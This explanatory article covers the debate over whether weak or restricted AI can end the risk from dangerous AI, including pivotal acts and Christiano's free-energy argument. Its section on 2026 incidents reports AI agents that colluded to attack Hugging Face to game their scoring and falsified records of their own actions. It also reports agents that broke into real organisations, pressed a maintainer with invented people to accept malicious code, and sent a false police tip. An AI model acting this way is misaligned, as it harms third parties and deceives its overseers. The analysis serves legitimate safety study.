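# Whether AI that is safe enough to help is enough to save humanity

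## What "safe enough" and "enough to save humanity" mean

Whether safe AI could protect humanity from unsafe AI is a disputed question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The proposal is to build only AI systems that are harmless, either because they are weak or because their makers have restricted them, and use them to counter the danger from stronger systems. The usual objection is that somebody else will build the stronger systems anyway, and that a harmless AI will not be able to stop them. Researchers have argued about this since the 2010s, often misunderstanding each other because "safe" and "enough" each have several meanings in the debate.

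### The catastrophe at issue

Both sides want to prevent humans from permanently losing control to an AI system. In many versions of this scenario, everyone dies. The system would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the broad kind of thinking that lets humans do physics or engineering, not just a single task such as chess. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short statement of the worry, starts from the claim that an AGI with scientific and technical ability would far outperform humans as soon as someone first builds it, or very soon after.

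The best-known account of what might follow is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order. It pays or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins, and so obtains microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. In a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, finds this story implausible. He thinks that long before an AI could do that, other AI systems would either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have transformed human research and development. But he also sees a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity,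 possibly in an abrupt coup. Both men are offering arguments rather than measurements, so their agreement is weak evidence about the size of the danger. They disagree about what would prevent the catastrophe.

An aligned AI reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including on tasks they cannot check. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen without anyone wanting it to, because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They adjust a large neural network until its behaviour scores well, and a system can score well for many reasons. Christiano points out that above some level of ability, a system with almost any motive would do well in training, because doing well is how it keeps its influence. Most unintended goals would give a very capable system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it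 off.

The danger also extends beyond any one careless company. The necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He gives no calculation for those figures, but the argument requires only that several developers gain this ability fairly soon after the leader. The period of risk lasts as long as someone could build a catastrophic AI and nothing reliably prevents it, so the leader cannot end it just by being careful.

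### Three ways of being safe

The simplest reason an AI might pose no threat is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a system is passively safe whatever its goals are, so nobody has to understand or trust them. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a sponge. A spam filter is a more useful example, because if it failed in the worst way its makers could think of, people would lose some mail.

Builders can also make a system safe by deliberately limiting its powers, even if it is far better than any human at some job. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a system that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users, and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which plans for the long term and acts on its own initiative. The appeal, according to Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI*, is that a task of limited scope may need only limited powers. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*,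 Drexler (2015) similarly looked for ways to get safe access to superhuman problem-solving.

A system with sound goals could do enormous harm but doesn't, because it is trying to do what its developers want. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, reserved the words "really safe" for this kind of agent. In his 2022 list, he compares running such a system to running a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

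When Yudkowsky denies that safe AI is enough, he means systems that are safe because they are weak. He does not deny that an AI with sound goals could save humanity, but he thinks nobody is on course to build one, even by his very low standard. He would accept an AGI that carries out the decisive task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. Christiano has in mind systems of middling strength, which people can align well enough to use and which become useful for research before any AI is catastrophically dangerous. Their safety comes partly from weakness and partly from sound goals. Drexler is interested in limits by design. An argument that weak systems cannot save anyone therefore does not apply to Drexler's proposal, and it applies to Christiano's only with a further premise about how much a system of middling strength can do.

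### Three standards of "enough"

A spam filter is safe and millions of people depend on it, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives Google Maps as an example of the same thing, and warns against replying that Maps might help researchers drive to work faster. So being safe and generally useful isn't enough, and the participants disagree about what more is needed.

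One standard is the yearly risk. Christiano expects that the world may reach no strong consensus about dangerous AI until it poses a "meaningful existential risk per year", and a natural measure of help is how far that number falls. Write r₁ for the chance of catastrophe in the first year, r₂ for the chance in the second year if the first went well, and so on. The chance of coming through n years is then

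(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

Suppose the risk to humanity's survival were a steady 10% a year. The chance of surviving twenty years would be about 12%. An AI that halved the yearly risk to 5% would raise that chance to about 36%, which is a very large benefit, but the chance of surviving a century would still be under 1%. For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly risk has to keep shrinking fast enough that the sum of all the yearly risks stays finite.

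Buying time is another kind of help, since it postpones the danger without necessarily reducing it. Yudkowsky said in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that it is still better for the world to end a year later than immediately. The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. If someone destroyed every chip factory on earth, others would rebuild them within a generation, and by then better algorithms might make it possible to run a dangerous AI on old hardware. For someone who expects catastrophe within two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers at least five times as long to solve alignment. But if they made no progress, the world would face the same danger when the delay ended.

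The most demanding standard, which Yudkowsky applies, is to end the period of risk, so that either nobody can build a catastrophic AI any more or something reliably stops those who try. Christiano also wants the period of risk to end, but he counts progress towards that. He writes that aligned AI systems can reduce the period of risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and consuming the "free energy", the unclaimed opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. An AI that did all this without ending the period of risk would meet the yearly-risk standard but not Yudkowsky's.

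### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's standard is a pivotal act, a single deliberate action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that prevents anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take. Yudkowsky says there are no pivotal weak acts, meaning pivotal acts that a passively safe AI could carry out.

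Arbital's published definition is somewhat wider and covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that decided the future for good or ill, including an AI wiping out humanity. This caused confusion because destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it, so a question such as "how hard are pivotal acts?" had two very different answers. An editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, then restricted the term to good events and named the bad ones "existential catastrophes". Older texts may use the word in the earlier sense.

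Arbital's article also warns readers not to stretch the term. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market, since neither would change the problem of dangerous AI. A world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies is a borderline case. The article gives the example of a dealer who turns over cards until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, a red one good and a black one fatal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The example assumes that each one-point gain should be judged alone, which the two sides dispute, so the category is not much use to someone who expects thirty such gains from different sources.

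One of Arbital's examples under the wider definition is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that each gets more than a year of thought out of an hour. Arbital counts this as pivotal even though it stops nobody from building anything and the researchers might still fail. Under the narrower definition, which Yudkowsky uses in 2022, it would count only if their work led to something that did stop the others.

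### How the question arose

An early form of the objection appears in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, had asked readers what questions would be safe to ask an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. One reader wondered why oracle safety mattered so much, since an AGI that does not destroy the world does not automatically save it from the next AGI.

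Yudkowsky worked on the same difficulty in a series of notes in the mid-2010s. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* treats it as an open problem to describe an AI whose limits make it much safer but which can still do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe. Telling humanity to build only oracles is no solution, because humanity lacks the coordination to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky examined an oracle that only proves theorems and concluded that concrete plans for restricted AIs often turn out to be either not very safe or not very useful. The text is half in note form and covers a single design, so this general conclusion rests more on his experience with such proposals than on the example.

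The term "pivotal act" took some years to spread. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* describes hearing it discussed only from 2020, and far more often after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and suggests that most people probably picked it up from context without reading the definition. On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published his list, in which he flatly denied that the open problem of the 2010s had any solution. Christiano replied within weeks and described his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, objected on other grounds in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He thought it harmful for any institution to plan on using a safe AGI to shut down everyone else's projects by force.

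From 2025, the argument focused increasingly on automated safety research, in which AI systems do part of the work of making AI safe. Christiano had predicted in 2022 that AI would speed up alignment research before becoming catastrophically dangerous. AI systems could now do enough ordinary research for people to begin testing his prediction.

Yudkowsky still holds that anything strong enough to end the period of risk is too strong to be passively safe. Christiano answers that no single system has to end it, because many smaller contributions can add up. Advocates of automated safety research want each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and they hope for a level of capability at which an AI can solve the safety problem but cannot yet overpower humanity. Drexler and others who favour limits by design think that a very capable system can do decisive work safely if its builders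 restrict its task and its means. Optimists expect many safe AI systems to hold off an unsafe one, while pessimists think that the attacker may need only one opening. Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), hopes that many institutions will bring about the needed change in separate steps, but sceptics doubt that institutions would use AI's help in time.

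## The case that a safe AI is too weak to prevent catastrophe

Yudkowsky makes this case over seven of the numbered points in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote them as answers to proposals that people kept bringing him, but together they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Within a few years of the first developer being able to build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to as well.
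2. A developer who builds a safe AI does not stop the others by doing so.
3. Stopping all of them takes great power.
4. No AI with that much power is passively safe.
5. So no passively safe AI can stop them, which means that there are no pivotal weak acts.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Suppose for simplicity that a single number measures how capable an AI is. Let D be the lowest level at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, and let S be the lowest level at which an AI could stop every other developer. A passively safe AI is below D, and an AI that can carry out a pivotal act is at S or above. An AI can be both only if S is lower than D. Yudkowsky claims that S is at least as high as D. Nobody has measured either level, so his argument is qualitative.

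### The sponge and the GPUs

Yudkowsky expects that as chips and algorithms improve, developers with less and less of the world's computing power will be able to build a dangerous system. If all the large companies agreed to hold back, they would only delay this. Preventing it would require halting all progress in hardware and software worldwide.

A developer who builds only harmless systems does not stop rivals from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is as passively safe as anything can be, but owning one does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He uses that laboratory, part of the company now called Meta, as an example of a careless rival because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. People often ask him why developers can't use AI only for some particular job that seems safe. He answers that the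 job either takes powerful thinking, and so isn't passively safe, or is safe but does nothing about the rival. For example, GPT-4, then an unreleased language model, could post well-sourced arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thinks this would be "cool" but would stop nobody. Even someone who stopped one company would face the same threat from an open-source group a year later.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a newcomer's introduction to the dangers of AI, makes the same point about developers who notice that their own system is dangerous. They may halt voluntarily, but that does not prevent anyone less cautious from continuing.

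In Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs, microscopic machines find and destroy the chips wherever they are. He would not choose this method himself, because the machines would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make the system directing them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because he thinks the public would currently find every known pivotal act unacceptable, and people can discuss how much power is needed without arguing over whether to use it if nobody advocates the act. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed, since burning the GPUs would be the actual plan if nothing easier would work. He tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could be used on a system strong enough to shut down every GPU in the world. In his experience, the system is usually either too weak to do this or no longer easy to align.

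Much depends on the word "mild". Yudkowsky doesn't work out what the least demanding pivotal act would be, so he can't show that it is nearly as demanding as burning the GPUs. If it were far easier, S might be lower than D.

Most of the dispute is about the premise that nothing so powerful is passively safe, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons for it. One is that if people could already stop the other developers, they would not need to wait for an AI to do it. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try. People would therefore have to rely on a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and such a system is no longer weak.

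His next reason is that the ability to do one task carries over to similar tasks. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works on red cars also works on blue ones. He expects the thinking required for a pivotal act to carry over in the same way, so an AI that can design machinery to find and destroy chips would have most of what it needs to design machinery that does something worse.

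He also argues from how developers train AI. A system usually becomes good at a task by attempting it many times, which developers can allow only where failures do no harm and use few resources. Nobody can make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to practise on something safe and then succeed at something far larger on more or less the first try. Yudkowsky knows of no case in which a safe level of ability, learned in a safe setting, would be enough to stop the next project. If an AI's skill did carry over that far, it would have abilities that its developers had never seen in use.

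### An example with six developers

One careful developer makes little difference to the overall risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that six developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If one developer's AI becomes perfectly safe and the others stay the same, the risk falls only to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

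A less safe AI can do better than this if it is strong enough. Suppose that the leading developer's system still carries its 10% risk but otherwise stops the other five before they build anything. The joint risk is then 10%. This is why Yudkowsky would take a powerful system with a real chance of disaster over a harmless one. Even so, the highest risk he would accept, just under 50%, would be worse in this example than doing nothing, which carries a risk of 47%. Accepting it makes sense only for someone who thinks that the background risk is much higher. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Six independent developers would each need a risk of about 32% to produce a joint risk of 90%, and making one of them perfectly safe would lower the total to 85%.

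The example assumes that the safe AI does not affect anyone else's risk. If it helped all six developers halve their risk, for instance by finding faults in their systems before release, the joint risk would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That is much lower than if only one developer eliminated its own risk, and Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky starts from possibilities of this kind. The example also assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If all six used the same methods and shared the same hidden flaw, they would succeed or fail together. The joint risk would then be 10%, and it would stay at 10% after one of them had fixed its own system.

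### What a failed search can show

Yudkowsky sees no reason why a pivotal weak act should exist. Part of his evidence that none does is that people have looked for one and not found one.

How much that counts for depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a pivotal weak act exists and that none does. If the search would have found an existing act 70% of the time, the chance that one exists after the search has failed is

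(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%.

If the search would have found it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%. There is reason to think the search was not very thorough. The people who looked came mostly from one small research community, and in 2022 they had to guess what moderately capable AI systems could do. If every known pivotal act is unacceptable to the public, as Yudkowsky says, someone who thought of a new one might well have chosen not to publish it.

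A better reason for his confidence is that the other developers would resist, using their own security staff and AI systems. An AI that could defeat them all could presumably also defeat the company that built it, which has much the same defences, so it wouldn't be weak. This is a good argument, but only about acts that developers would oppose. If a weak AI helped to find a cheap and reliable way of making strong AI safe, most developers would have no reason to oppose the method, though Yudkowsky would point out that a single developer who ignored it could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

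His definition also makes the search harder, because a pivotal weak act has to be something that people cannot already do without AI. This rules out treaties and inspections. Yet MIRI's own remedy is of that kind. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who can order a shutdown. None of this requires an AI that is cleverer than the people using it. The power needed to stop every developer can therefore be political, and a passively safe AI could help those who hold it, for example by keeping track of chips. Such an AI would not be carrying out a pivotal act, so Yudkowsky's claim would still hold, but it would rule out less than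 it appears to. MIRI worries that even clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will to halt, and that a shutdown will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on AI.

### Work that needs many hands

The dilemma about waiting for AI is incomplete. People may be unable to do something because nobody understands how, or because it would take too much labor. A thousand experts would need a thousand years to finish a job of a million person-years, but a million copies of an AI no better than any one of those experts could finish it in a year. Each copy would be doing work that people already know how to do, so the fact that people haven't done the job would not show that it takes a superhuman mind.

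AI systems already do some work of this kind. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had more than 70,000 messages and files to go through, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Three people could not have read all this in six days. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing access, which OpenAI provided free. But they also describe the AI agents they used as often unreliable, so these agents could not fully replace human judgement.

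Yudkowsky's side can use the same incident to reply that many ordinary workers together aren't necessarily weak. Wijk and colleagues found that the attacking agents, by cooperating, reached milestones that none could have reached alone. MIRI says a superintelligence would amount to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking in a week. The copies in the million-copy example are slower and less brilliant, but there are a great many of them. Whether they are passively safe depends on what they could do together, and testing one copy will not settle that.

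Yudkowsky's dilemma fails as stated, because people can understand some work that they couldn't do themselves. His critics still have to name a task that takes enormous labour, stays harmless when a million copies of an AI do it, and would end the period of risk. Most of those who try suggest AI safety research. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for work that complex.

### Safety that does not come from weakness

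Yudkowsky accepts that a stronger system might carry out a pivotal act safely even if no weak one can. But such a system would be able to kill everybody, and its builders would be relying on having designed it not to. He sees this as the alignment problem again, and his argument is meant to show that nobody can avoid it by using only weak systems.

MIRI is equally doubtful about relying on restrictions. A company could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection and no human contact, but it would then be useless. Companies build AI to change the world, and they give it the access it needs to do so. According to MIRI, if the system has the wrong goals, nobody can safely use it for any complex operation in the real world.

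These are the two ends of a long range, and MIRI says less about the middle, where a system does useful work under restrictions that would stop most of what it might try. Kraus (2025) gives some examples in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Cheap, fast language models could continuously read a stronger system's memory, output and emails for signs of malice. AI companies could make it harder for a system to steal a copy of itself, and biology laboratories could make it harder for anyone to start a pandemic. Measures like these would raise D, the level of ability at which a misaligned AI becomes catastrophic, without making the AI less able. They would probably do more against a moderately superhuman system than against the kind MIRI has in mind.

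Kraus also questions whether there is a sharp line between safe and dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so relying on the earlier tests would be like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp break. Perhaps they assume that machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, as intelligence did between chimpanzees and humans. If it rises gradually instead, methods that work on one generation of AI may remain useful for the next.

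Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in ability, though. Even if ability rises smoothly, there will be a first system whose failure people could not undo, and whoever runs it will not have had a failure of that size to learn from. But gradual progress changes how much people know by the time they build that system. If there is a long period in which AI systems can do serious but survivable damage, developers will see many smaller failures first, and can find out whether weakness, training or supervision had kept their systems safe. The incidents of 2026 were failures of this smaller kind.

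### Agents that went out of bounds in 2026

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real people or organisations. In all three cases the agents were taking hacking tests, and the testers had left off some of the safeguards that public models normally have. Nobody has shown that any of these systems could have caused a global catastrophe, so by that standard they were passively safe.

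The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of the incidents. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 later joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though always on a small scale.

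Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It had detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI. OpenAI, by contrast, did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found the evidence against its agents on 20 July.

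The outside investigation mostly covered a single week, some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The researchers say that, unless they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database and several hundred rows of real data. In another, a harmful software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing, and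 neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company has an obvious interest in this milder explanation. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. This pattern is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases that were not part of a controlled comparison.

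The UK institute's figures are more worrying, because they come from a much smaller total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, taking 19 actions in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped everything within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm in the real world. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so the 8% of runs that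 went wrong is weak evidence of how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

A later review makes it harder to blame the whole incident on the model's confusion. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged the risk of harm and continued. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Such a large difference under similar conditions suggests that training has a large effect on behavior. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

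Less capable models have overstepped too. The Associated Press also lists a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating and carrying out example tasks. The website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it. METR, the research organisation where two of the three Hugging Face investigators work, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

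Yudkowsky's side can fairly claim that weakness did not keep these agents within bounds. To call a system passively safe, someone has to estimate the worst it could do, and capable organisations got that estimate wrong. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. If so, people who use those models are relying on protections that somebody has to maintain, much as Yudkowsky said of nuclear cores, and no longer on the models being too weak to break into anything.

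His opponents can point out that the harm was limited and that people found it. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, Hugging Face caught the intrusion, and all three testers later tightened their monitoring or controls. Yudkowsky expects this ordinary process of learning from failure to be unavailable when it matters most, but it was still available in 2026. However, other cases may have gone unnoticed, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its own. The agents were also trying to get test results, so the limited harm doesn't show how much damage they could have done if that had been their aim.

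None of the incidents shows whether S is lower than D, because no agent was attempting anything like a pivotal act. They do show that AI can break into a company's systems well before anyone has used it to make the world safe from other AI. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, thinks there may be little time left to learn from such failures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though there is no scale on which to check that figure. At the end of August 2026 she made a more definite forecast, that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. She added that the next warning might be less clear, because agents that wanted to hide from people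 could cover their tracks much better than these did.

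## The case that many smaller contributions can be enough

Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's worry but doesn't think one act has to remove the danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" because many different uses of AI can each remove part of the risk. This makes a moderately capable system much more valuable. A system that does a tenth of what is needed fails by Yudkowsky's standard, but Christiano would count it as progress that other contributions can add to.

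### What the contributions would be

Christiano's first hope is that aligned AI will advance safety research. He expected AI systems to make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they would also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, since AI systems may fail where humans did. But he thinks it undermines the story in which AI rapidly improves itself while alignment research makes no progress.

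Aligned AI could also help show people convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano explained that most people don't want to build an AI that will turn against them, so the clearer the danger is, the more of them can do something about it. A developer with a vague sense that improvising might go badly will probably keep improvising, but may stop if given a strong argument that it cannot work. Still, Christiano wrote in 2022 that even a danger people agreed on might well meet a "totally unproductive" response.

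The remaining contribution is for aligned systems to use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would grow on, by taking economic opportunities before it does.

Christiano also has a political objection to pivotal acts. Many of Yudkowsky's examples require an AI company to gain overwhelming power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the company dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks they would respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky expects. To prefer this route, a company would have to be extremely confident that ordinary politics could not restrict access to the computers. Christiano admits that restricting access politically would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

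He also responds to the argument that nobody can practise for a pivotal act on harmless tasks. He says early powerful systems will probably learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that involve many humans at first and fewer over time, so no system has to go straight from a safe exercise to saving the world. This answers only part of the worry, because a large project can do things that none of its members practised, as OpenAI's agents did when they cooperated to attack Hugging Face.

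### How the free energy would run out

In physics, free energy is energy that is available to do work. Here it covers such things as badly secured computers, easy profits and influence that nobody has claimed. Christiano's argument has five steps:

1. A dangerous AI starts out with few resources of its own, so it has to grow before it can overpower humanity.
2. It can grow explosively only where it has no serious competition. If it alone can do a million people's office work for almost nothing, it will soon be rich. If it alone can find the flaws in most of the world's servers, it can take them over.
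3. Slightly weaker aligned systems arrive earlier. They do the office work, and their owners use them to find and repair the flaws.
4. The dangerous AI then gains less from each thing it tries, and grows more slowly.
5. Slower growth gives people, and the AI systems working for them, time to notice and respond.

Christiano has said he also has in mind better technology for armies and police, so that a misaligned AI would have no great advantage over them. If nobody can fix the world's vulnerable computers in time, he imagines aligned AI systems breaking into them before an unaligned AI can use them.

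Whether a dangerous AI overtakes everyone else depends on how much faster its resources grow than theirs. Suppose it begins with a thousandth of the resources everyone else has. If its resources double every month while everyone else's stay the same, it overtakes them in ten months. If its resources grow by 10% a month instead, it takes about six years. If everyone else's resources also grow by 10% a month, it never catches up.

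For this to work, aligned AI has to be about as good and as cheap as unaligned AI. In the 2019 interview, Christiano said he cares more about this than MIRI does, and that MIRI would more readily settle for an AI that does one thing. The difference follows from their strategies. A pivotal act needs one system to work once, so its builders could accept a very high cost. Using up the free energy requires businesses all over the world to choose aligned systems for ordinary work. If those systems cost twice as much to run, many businesses would choose unaligned ones, which would then take the opportunities themselves.

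One early reader of Christiano's post liked the general approach but doubted that it would cover every route to catastrophe. Competition encourages defences only against attacks that competitors want to make. Rival powers spy on each other, so they have good reason to secure their computers. But none of them wants to release a plague that kills everybody, so their rivalry won't necessarily produce a defence against one. An intelligent attacker will look for whichever route is still undefended. A sophisticated economy may also be easier to disrupt, because its firms have set up their supply chains to be profitable in peacetime.

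The free-energy argument has serious limits. It works well against an AI that must become rich and powerful before it can do irreversible harm, but does little against one that could kill most people without much wealth or power. It also assumes that the AI systems doing the jobs and controlling the networks and weapons are aligned. If their developers are wrong about that, a misaligned AI will not need to seize those resources, because people will have handed them over.

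### What smaller contributions do to the odds

Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, but that the period of risk lasts only 15 years. Humanity's chance of getting through is

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%.

If AI halves the yearly risk, the chance rises to

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%.

If it also halves the length of the period, for example by helping researchers to solve alignment sooner, the chance becomes

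0.95⁷·⁵ ≈ 68%.

Nobody has measured the yearly risk, and these numbers are only for illustration. But 10% is close to one of Christiano's recent guesses. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying the risk over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%.

The halving could come from many small contributions. Suppose that ten contributions each cut the remaining yearly risk by 7%. One alone would lower the risk from 10% to 9.3% and raise the chance of surviving the 15 years from 21% to 23%, too small a gain to be called pivotal. All ten together would lower the yearly risk to about 4.8% and raise the chance of survival to about 48%.

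Christiano reasoned in a similar way in 2019, describing several "saving throws", a role-playing term for dice rolls that can still avert a disaster. Perhaps alignment is not a real problem. If it is, ordinary effort may be enough, or theorists may solve it on paper in advance. If they can't, people may decline to build the dangerous systems. If each of these four had an independent even chance of working, the chance of a bad outcome would be one in sixteen. Christiano pointed out that they aren't independent, because a civilisation too incompetent to solve alignment is also more likely to build the dangerous systems anyway. But partial successes can add up, so some theory, some luck about the difficulty of the problem and some restraint might be enough together even if none of them would be enough alone.

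Yudkowsky can accept all this arithmetic and still object that the period of risk has to end. Under any constant yearly risk, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, and cutting the risk from 5% to 1% only makes that decline take about five times as long. If AI's help only lowers the risk to some fixed level above zero, it delays catastrophe without preventing it.

A period of risk can end without anyone performing a single decisive act. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 10% and steady improvements make it a fifth lower each year than the year before. The chance of surviving forever is then about 60%. If the risk falls by only a twentieth each year, the chance is about 13%. So the contributions have to keep coming and lower the risk quickly. Yudkowsky expects the opposite trend, because better chips and algorithms will let more people build a dangerous system. Smaller contributions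 would have to offset that added risk as well as reduce the risk that already exists.

The two sides also disagree about how far ahead people today must secure the future. According to AI Impacts, Christiano understands MIRI to want a guarantee that nobody will ever create an unaligned intelligence. He would be content to leave the next generation of intelligences, which he expects to be mostly AI systems, in about as good a position as humans are in now. Merely keeping the same odds in each generation would not be enough, because an 80% chance of success each time gives only about an 11% chance of ten successes in a row. Christiano is relying on each generation to be smarter than the last and so better able to deal with its successors. MIRI's intuition, as he describes it, is that things may gradually unravel from one generation to the next.

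### Why the argument needs gradual progress

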